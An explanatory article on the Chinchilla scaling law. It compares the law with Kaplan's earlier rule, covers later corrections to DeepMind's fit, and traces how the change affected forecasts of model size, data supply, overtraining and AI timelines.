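# How the Chinchilla Scaling Law Changed AI Forecasts and Compute-Based Regulation

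## 2020 to 2022: two rules for spending a training budget

The Chinchilla scaling law is an empirical rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from the Google-owned AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced the law and tested it by building a model called Chinchilla. The law replaced an earlier one from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which was derived from smaller experiments and favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text. The change also mattered to forecasters of AI progress and to governments that later regulated AI by training computation, because both had to judge how capable a model a given amount of computation could produce.

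A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens in the training run. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

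These quantities obey a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

The six comes from counting operations per token. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

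A budget therefore fixes the product of N and D, so a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the amount of training text. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to absorb its training text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has learned much. The compute-optimal split is between these extremes, where the loss is lowest for that budget. The OpenAI and DeepMind teams both wanted to find this split and learn how it changes as budgets grow.

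### The Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell along smooth power laws, and with plenty of text, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. The team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data" and that a developer on a fixed compute budget should train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above its eventual level. In their fits, the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so ten times the compute meant about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

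OpenAI acted on this within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The paper explained that Kaplan's analysis had led OpenAI to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Other developers followed. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind's own Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), had 280 billion. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) described a Microsoft and Nvidia model that was three times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text, 270 billion tokens.

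Token counts probably stayed flat partly because developers copied GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the 300 billion figure both to Kaplan's rule and to GPT-3's training set-up. By Kaplan's exponents alone, the Microsoft and Nvidia model would have been trained on about 30% more text than GPT-3. A shortage of text does not explain the flat counts, since Gopher was trained on only 12.8% of the tokens in DeepMind's dataset.

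### Chinchilla's three estimates

The DeepMind team measured the trade-off again by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways.

For one estimate, the team trained each of a fixed set of model sizes four times, over token counts that spanned a factor of 16, and plotted how loss fell with compute in every run. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they noted the size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. The best model size (N) and the best token count (D) both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

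For its fixed-compute profiles, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" set nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. At every budget, final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. Fitting these best sizes across the nine budgets gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. With so few points, the 80% interval for the parameter exponent is wide, from 0.46 to 0.53, but still well below the earlier rule's 0.73.

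The last estimate fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because language is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. On a fixed budget, raising N reduces the size penalty but increases the data penalty, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this condition means that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The exponents came out at 0.46 and 0.54, so the best D grows slightly faster than the best N, although other researchers later found errors in this fit.

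The formula also shows that Gopher was held back more by limited data than by limited size. With the constants as printed, its size added about 0.05 to its loss and its data about 0.25. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes nearly the same compute, size adds about 0.08 and data about 0.16, so the total is lower.

All three estimates implied that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. The fixed-compute method gave similar results on two other datasets, with parameter exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code. Doubling the model therefore means doubling the training text, so compute has to grow with the square of model size.

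The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less well supported than the rule that parameters and tokens should grow equally. Chinchilla itself used that ratio, the training-curve method gives almost the same ratio at every size, and a replication on another public dataset also found a ratio near 20. But *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), an explanatory essay, points out that DeepMind's general claim concerns the exponents. The ratio can shift with the dataset and the model's design, and a developer with cleaner text might need fewer tokens.

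### The test against Gopher

For Gopher's compute budget, the three estimates put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, but DeepMind's fuller counts put Gopher at 5.8 to 6.3 × 10^23, so the two budgets were about equal.

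Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also needed about a quarter as much compute to run, because the compute required to generate text rises with the number of parameters.

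The comparison had two weaknesses. Chinchilla used a newer version of the algorithm that updates the parameters, which lowered loss by itself in side experiments, and DeepMind had no other large runs to compare with these two. A smaller comparison at 10^21 FLOP was better controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model with 2.8 billion parameters, roughly the size their own rule gave, and another with 4.7 billion, the size they derived from Kaplan's rule. Both used the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

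### Why the two answers differed

DeepMind itself attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and this produces much of the final improvement in loss. Kaplan's team used one schedule, long enough for about 130 billion tokens, and measured loss partway through, while the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. DeepMind's team also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

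Two papers from 2024 upheld the Chinchilla exponents and found that the learning-rate schedule explained little of the difference from Kaplan's result. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and corrected it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team got 0.88 from the raw fit and then adjusted it for batch size, the amount of text per training step.

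| Set-up, each line building on the last | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, decay removed | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models had to train on more text than they needed just to finish it. That inflated the best token count at low budgets and made the count seem to grow slowly as budgets rose. Matching the learning-rate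 decay to the length of each run, the correction DeepMind had thought essential, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last set-up reached 0.50 with no decay.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used algebra to explain most of the difference between the two rules. Kaplan's parameter count, N, excluded the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into the lists of numbers a model works on. This table is a trivial share of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's loss formula in Kaplan's units and restricted it to Kaplan's range of sizes, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and, from the same runs, got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

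The two papers explain Kaplan's error a little differently. Pearce and Song set out to explain his adjusted exponent of 0.73, and counting and small scale are enough to produce it. Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88 and had to include the warmup and the tuning as well. DeepMind seems to have had the right exponent but a largely mistaken explanation of why Kaplan's was wrong. All of these errors shrink as models grow. Kaplan's exponent was a fair description of small models under his team's way of counting, and the problem came from applying it to far larger budgets.

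### What 10^26 FLOP buys under each rule

A budget of 10^26 FLOP, which lawmakers later used as a threshold, is about 170 times Gopher's. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so this budget would train a model with about 0.91 trillion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens.

Kaplan's exponents give only growth rates, so the calculation requires a starting model. By the 6ND formula, training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is 317 times that. With 317 times the compute, parameters grow by a factor of 317^0.73, or about 67, and tokens by 317^0.27, or about 4.7. Scaling up GPT-3 by these factors gives a model with about 12 trillion parameters, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

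| Basis of the calculation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion | 20 |
| Kaplan's exponents, scaled up from GPT-3 | 12 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.12 |
| Kaplan's exponents with his team's own constant | 35 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.014 |

The last line shows how much the result depends on the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues published a constant along with their exponent, and their formula gives about 520 billion parameters for GPT-3's budget, three times the size OpenAI chose. The same threefold gap remains at 10^26 FLOP. They also warned that their trends contradict one another at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and must break down by then. The Kaplan lines therefore extend the exponents well past the point where the team expected them to hold.

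The Chinchilla line agrees closely with DeepMind's published projections from the training-curve method, which pair a 1-trillion-parameter model with 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Scaled down to 10^26 FLOP, that is about 0.89 trillion parameters and 19 trillion tokens. The fitted formula, by contrast, gives a compute-optimal budget of 5.65 × 10^26 FLOP and 94 trillion tokens for a 1-trillion-parameter model. At 10^26 FLOP, its best model would have roughly half the parameters in the table. DeepMind's methods therefore differ by a factor of about two at this scale, much less than the factor of 13 or more between the two rules.

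How much compute the wrong split wastes also depends on the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much compute a developer would save by switching from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's, assuming Chinchilla's is correct. Within the range Kaplan tested, the two require about the same compute, but at the scale of 2023, switching cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.7. The figure assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's split, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they were.

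## 2022: how forecasters revised model size, data and timelines

Kaplan's rule had also influenced forecasts of AI progress by giving forecasters a reason to treat parameter counts as a guide to a model's abilities. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón collected parameter counts for 139 machine learning systems dating from 1952 onwards. They described the results in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, now published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They cited Kaplan's paper as evidence that size matters for performance, and added that developers usually made parameter counts easy to find. In their data, models of all kinds doubled in size every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018. After that, language models doubled every four to eight months.

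The team judged these slopes by eye, and elsewhere in the article gave the later doubling time as three to five months. They also warned that training compute and dataset size were arguably more important than model size. But a forecaster who took the trend at face value, starting from the 530 billion parameters of the Microsoft and Nvidia model in early 2022 and doubling every six months, would have expected models with about 34 trillion parameters three years later. Three months after the Chinchilla paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) reported in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* that language models had grown by five orders of magnitude in four years.

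### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used model size differently, to estimate when someone would build transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, which would mean doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

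In her main method, Cotra chose a model size that would need roughly as much computation to run as a human brain performs, then used scaling laws to estimate how much data such a model would need. She calculated the training compute from the size and data, and used forecasts of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending to estimate the year when a developer could afford it. Cotra considered several anchors of this kind and gave them a combined weight of 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The other 10% covered the possibility that all of them were far too low.

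Cotra assumed that the data needed for a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8, an exponent she based largely on Kaplan's results. This was already closer to the Chinchilla rule, under which data grows in proportion to N, than to Kaplan's advice on allocating compute. That advice was to scale tokens as C^0.27 and parameters as C^0.73, where C is compute, which implies that data grows only as N^0.37.

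The AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated the effect on forecasts in a forum thread started by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) two days after DeepMind's paper appeared. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, changing the exponent that relates data to model size from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the required data by 100,000^0.2, or ten. The required compute also rises tenfold, which Hilton thought would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone relying on this part of Cotra's model.

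The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that developers now knew how to reach any given performance with less compute, so the forecast dates should move earlier. nostalgebraist agreed that this was true in practice, unless developers had trouble finding enough data, and explained why Cotra's method instead moved them later. The method sets the model's size from the brain's computation, so a discovery that makes smaller models better doesn't reduce that size and only increases the data required. nostalgebraist then checked the report and found that Cotra had allowed for a wide range of exponents, with substantial weight on 1 or more, which made the correction less important.

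Cotra (2022) counted Chinchilla as a reason for longer timelines, but other considerations outweighed it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and put even odds on its arrival by 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought transformative AI required only automating most AI research, because the automated researchers could then produce the rest. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. That correction alone would roughly cancel the tenfold increase in Hilton's example.

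One commenter told Cotra that a better scaling rule could only bring transformative AI closer, since the old way of training still worked. Another replied that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. The new rule reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss but increases the compute needed to train a brain-sized model as well as possible.

The case for the second target, which keeps the brain's size and applies Chinchilla's ratio to it, is weak. A third commenter noted that a brain can get more data only by living longer or processing faster, both of which have biological drawbacks. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, in which case a much smaller model trained on more text could match them. Others doubted that a law measured on language models applies to brains, because people learn language from a tiny fraction of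 the text that models use.

The data exponent also turned out to be a minor problem for Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She put it at about 30% a year, while the retrospective puts it at 200%. At those rates, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten in less than three years.

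### Nardo's revised trends

*How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) was the most detailed attempt to redo the forecasts. Cleo Nardo wrote it during a six-hour paid work trial for Epoch, using the 45 language models from 2018 to August 2022 for which Epoch's researchers had recorded both parameters and data. Nardo fitted one growth trend to parameters and another to data, then calculated how both would have grown if developers had divided the same compute between them exactly as Kaplan's or DeepMind's formula recommended.

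| Growth per year, 2018 to 2022 | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | ×4.1 | ×1.7 |
| Actual trend | ×3.0 | ×2.3 |
| DeepMind's fitted formula | ×2.4 | ×2.8 |

Developers had followed neither rule exactly, which surprised Nardo because most of them accepted Kaplan's. But the sample gives only limited evidence about their intentions because it mixes small models from 2018 with much larger ones from 2021. The average therefore shows steady growth in training data, even though the largest models stayed near 300 billion tokens.

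Nardo expected developers to switch to the Chinchilla rule at once. Under Nardo's equations, a typical model's parameter count would fall by roughly two-thirds in April 2022 and then grow more slowly than before, while the number of training tokens would about double and then grow faster. A forecast that extended the 2021 parameter trend would therefore overestimate both model size and its growth rate.

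Nardo calculated that Google could have saved about $9 million of the $12 million cost of training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. DeepMind's formula gives PaLM a loss of 1.94. According to Nardo, a model with 45 billion parameters trained on 1.75 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with 25% of the compute. The training cost is uncertain, since the estimate Nardo used ranges from $9 million to $23 million. The calculation also depends on DeepMind's flawed fit, and nobody trained the smaller model to check it.

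### Text as the new constraint

If data had to grow as fast as parameters, developers would need far more text than they had planned for. In July 2022, nostalgebraist made this case in the essay *chinchilla's wild implications*, using DeepMind's fitted formula to suggest that developers might be "running out of data", as Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* later put it. The essay estimated the total publicly available text at about 3.2 trillion tokens.

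According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens, the usual amount before Chinchilla, would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than the 1.937 calculated for Chinchilla. The difference is far too small to take literally, but the formula implies that developers could gain almost nothing more from larger models without more training text.

A stock of 3.2 trillion tokens would not have lasted long. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with 160 billion parameters. That training run would take about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, only five times Chinchilla's budget. A developer with more compute would have to build a larger model than the rule recommends or train on the same text several times.

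Nardo projected that the largest datasets would reach the estimated supply of text, 3.2 trillion tokens, in May 2025 on the old trend and in December 2023 on the Chinchilla trend. After that, any further compute would have to go into parameters. Model size would therefore grow faster for more than a year on the Chinchilla trend than on the old one, even though Chinchilla favoured smaller models. Nardo trusted this implication the most of the eight in the study.

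Nardo also expected scarce text to favour companies with large private collections, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, and based an argument about international coordination on how few such companies there are. Nardo expected AI to learn tasks with plenty of training material sooner than tasks with little. It should therefore improve faster at elementary mathematics, where developers can generate unlimited examples, than at high-school biology.

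Several readers thought the 3.2 trillion figure was too low to be a real ceiling. One of Cotra's commenters noted that it left out audio and video transcripts, private messages and email. A reader of Nardo's study expected developers to generate text with models and keep only what passed a quality test. Another of Cotra's commenters predicted that the shortage would seem less pressing by 2025 because so many researchers were now working on data efficiency.

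### Shorter or longer timelines?

The simplest argument for shorter timelines was that developers could use Chinchilla's result immediately. In April, Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2022), that language models would soon improve greatly "without costing more to develop". DeepMind already had evidence for this. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022, more than a year early. Gopher had fallen short of it with about the same compute, so Chinchilla's success came mostly from using that compute better.

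Still, a one-time gain does not shift a long forecast very far. In Nardo's data, parameters multiplied by tokens, which is proportional to compute, grew by a factor of 6.8 a year. At this rate, the fourfold saving on PaLM equals about nine months of growth. Hilton made a similar point to Kokotajlo in nostalgebraist's thread. He said the improvement would have to amount to several years of unexpected progress to offset the delay in Cotra's model, and he did not think it came close.

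Some readers thought the shape of the new law was a reason for longer timelines. Kaplan's loss curve falls towards zero, whereas DeepMind's levels off at 1.69. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post by Nardo, plotted both against compute. By its equations, they agree to within 1% at 10^21 FLOP, but Kaplan's curve passes below 1.69 before 10^24 FLOP, while DeepMind's is still above 1.9. Kaplan's team had said themselves that their curve could not continue indefinitely, so Nardo declined to draw a conclusion about timelines from the comparison, although it looks like bad news for anyone who had extended that curve. The post also cautioned that nobody knew how loss translates into practical ability.

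The sharpest disagreement was about data efficiency. Nardo argued that there must be considerable room for better algorithms, because people become fluent with far less text than a language model needs. Under Kaplan's law, parameters had seemed to be the scarce resource, and comparison with the brain gives no similar reason for optimism about them, because the brain has more parameters than any model did. Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the study, also compared models with people, but concluded that the existing approach could not scale to human-level AI at all.

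Felix Hofstätter, another commenter, asked why dependence on new ideas should shorten timelines when nobody can count on having them. Nardo answered with an analogy. A friend reaches the halfway point of a marathon in an hour and a half, and you expect her to finish in four hours. If you then learn that she has been running with her shoelaces untied, you should expect her to finish sooner, because she has done well despite a handicap she may be able to fix. Language models had likewise become impressive despite using data badly.

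Two commenters objected to this. Paradiddle pointed out that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, while research programmes can stall for years because nobody has the right idea. Matt Goldenberg added that each improvement found leaves one fewer to find, so the direction of the update depends on how many improvements a forecaster had expected.

The analogy shows that a known flaw in a successful system can mean the system has room to improve, but it doesn't help predict when someone will fix the flaw, which a timeline has to estimate. Nardo seems to have recognised this, ranking the argument from future algorithms last of the eight in confidence. The stronger argument for shorter timelines was the immediate gain, which required more text but no new ideas. Text was not yet scarce in 2022, since DeepMind had left most of Gopher's dataset unused.

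### How the forecasts turned out

Nardo was right that datasets would grow much faster. In April 2024, Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nardo's equations, extended to that month without any limit on text, give about 1.3 trillion tokens on the old trend and 4.4 trillion on the Chinchilla trend. Llama 3 was a large project, not a typical model, but it used almost five times as many tokens as the supposed ceiling of 3.2 trillion. Part of the excess came from deliberate overtraining, which Nardo had not considered. The predicted drop in model size is harder to check because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stopped publishing the parameter counts of their leading models.

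Epoch also came to expect the supply of text to last longer. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues revised the analysis and estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They projected that if trends continued, developers would use all of it in a single training run between 2026 and 2032, or somewhat earlier if they overtrained heavily.

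The two totals measure slightly different things, because Epoch AI adjusted its total for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. But Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion is still 94 times nostalgebraist's figure. Its 90% interval runs from 100 trillion, which is 31 times nostalgebraist's figure, to 1,000 trillion.

This difference matters even more for compute, which grows with the square of the data under the Chinchilla rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 9,000 times the limit for 3.2 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal training on public text would have run out of data well short of 10^26 FLOP under the lower figure, but can continue to 270 times that amount under the higher one.

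Concern about the supply of text continued despite the larger estimate. When the revised study came out, PBS's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure more data, much as Nardo had expected companies to do if text was scarce. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that the field might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up human writing.

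## 2023 to 2026: corrections, overtraining and estimates of progress

In 2023, Epoch AI used DeepMind's loss formula to forecast transformative AI, without Cotra's comparison with the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the method, which Epoch called the Direct Approach.

### From loss to a forecast

The method starts from the gap between a model's loss, L, and the formula's minimum, E. If E is the true unpredictability of human writing, the gap measures how much the model's text differs from human text, per token. Someone trying to tell the two apart gains evidence at that rate. An ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly, starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, needs on average about this many tokens:

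1.76 / (L − E)

People notice far less than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens the judge would need by a "slowdown" factor and call the result the model's k-performance. DeepMind's published constants put Chinchilla's gap at about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need seven tokens to identify its writing. A person 50 times slower would need about 350.

The forecast then assumes that a model is competent at a task if experts cannot distinguish its work from a human expert's. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, a program probably plays at about grandmaster level if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell it from another grandmaster and most games are shorter than that. But a program can also play Go superbly without playing like a person, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

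Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* used the bound to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. It treated writing a scientific paper as the transformative task and used an internal poll to set the required k-performance (80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens) and the slowdown (median of 53). At the middle of both ranges, the gap has to shrink to about 0.0044, which takes roughly 10^35 FLOP by DeepMind's published formula. Epoch scaled down its compute requirements because they were an upper bound, then combined them with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The January 2024 update gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch warned that this was an extrapolation and not its overall view.

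This method was simpler than Cotra's, which had many more free parameters, but it relied on extrapolating one formula. DeepMind had fitted that formula to runs of up to about 10^22 FLOP, and the forecast extended it by some 13 orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the forecast, and the exponents turned out to be wrong.

### What was wrong with DeepMind's fit

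In 2024, Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the Chinchilla paper's fit. DeepMind had not released the data, so they recovered part of it from a chart in the paper. They converted the chart to a format that stores each point's coordinates and colour, then read model size and compute from the coordinates and loss from the colour. This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had unusually high losses and used very little training text for the size of the model, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

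| | DeepMind's fit, unrounded | Epoch's corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

Part of the error came from rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was in the fitting. DeepMind's team averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Epoch AI calculated that such precision would have required about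 600,000 training runs.

The corrected formula agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. At 10^26 FLOP, it gives a model with about 1.0 trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, close to the result from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The correction therefore strengthened the case for the Chinchilla rule, but forecasts that had used the original formula directly needed revision. Epoch AI listed several, including nostalgebraist's essay and some of its own work.

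With the corrected coefficients, nostalgebraist's infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.949, better than Chinchilla's 1.974. Nardo's estimate of how much of PaLM's compute a better split would have saved falls from 75% to about 42%. In the Direct Approach, the requirement at the middle of Epoch's ranges drops from about 10^35 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 400, which would bring the forecast forward if nothing else changed. But the new coefficients are also uncertain. The standard error on B is more than half its value, so the lower requirement is still very rough.

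In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found another discrepancy. For all 50 models that DeepMind listed, the stated parameter count differed from the count given by a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. They repeated Epoch's fit with the stated counts, the standard counts and a third set that matched most of DeepMind's figures. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with all three.

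They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because the addition changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage. Kaplan's omission of the embedding parameters was an error of this kind. The study is evidence that the rule holds up despite counting mistakes, but it uses the same DeepMind runs and so cannot show whether the rule holds for other datasets or at today's budgets.

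### Why developers overtrain

The Chinchilla rule minimises only the compute used for training. A developer also needs compute to run the model, about 2N operations per token for N parameters, so a popular model can take more compute to run than it did to train. As Epoch AI explained, it is then usually better to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends.

The corrected formula gives the extra compute needed to reach the same loss with a smaller model. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is α/β, or 0.951, times the size penalty, so if the size penalty is 1, the two add up to 1.951. Halving the model raises the size penalty to 2^0.3478, or 1.273, so the data penalty has to fall to 0.678 to keep the loss the same. That takes (0.951/0.678)^(1/0.3658), or about 2.5, times as many tokens. With half the parameters, training then takes 1.26 times the compute. By the same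 calculation, a model a quarter of the size needs 17.9 times the tokens and 4.47 times the compute.

| Model size | Tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.26 | 100 |
| A quarter | 17.9 | 4.47 | 1,430 |

These multiples are the same at every compute budget. A model smaller than about a seventh of the optimal size can't match the optimal model's loss with any amount of text, because the penalty for its size alone exceeds the optimal model's combined penalties for limited size and data. DeepMind's printed constants understate the compute that overtraining needs, giving 1.21 times the optimal amount for a model half the optimal size and 2.9 times for one a quarter of the size.

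A half-size version of Chinchilla would have 35 billion parameters and need 3.5 trillion training tokens to match the original. Training it would take about 1.5 × 10^23 more FLOP, but it would save 7 × 10^10 FLOP on each token processed afterwards, so it would use less compute in total after about 2.2 trillion tokens. Halving the size again, to a quarter of the original, would save compute only after about 54 trillion tokens. These figures count operations, not money, but they show why moderate overtraining is an easy choice for a widely used model and extreme overtraining is not.

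Published ratios of training tokens to parameters have risen far above 20. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to roughly 210 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version and 1,900 for the 8-billion one. The largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, had only about 39. Meta estimated from its experiments that the compute-optimal ratio was near 40 at that scale, so this model was hardly overtrained.

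Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These active parameters are the relevant ones to count, because they determine the compute per token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, had about 400 training tokens per active parameter, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model of 2025 had about 1,600. Such ratios overstate how overtrained the models are, because the compute-optimal ratio is higher for a mixture of experts, perhaps three times higher when an eighth of the parameters are active.

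### Guessing the size of undisclosed models

Outsiders estimate the undisclosed sizes of leading models from their speed and price, because a smaller model generates text faster and more cheaply on the same hardware. In late 2024, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. GPT-4, from 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Leading models had apparently shrunk after GPT-4 while becoming more capable, although the parameter trends of 2021 had suggested they would grow.

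Analysts can also infer a model's size from its training compute if they assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, at 120 tokens per active parameter. If N is the number of active parameters, then 6 × N × 120N = 3 × 10^26, which gives an N of about 650 billion. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had used less compute than outsiders thought. Nesov lowered his guess to about 450 billion in a reply to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

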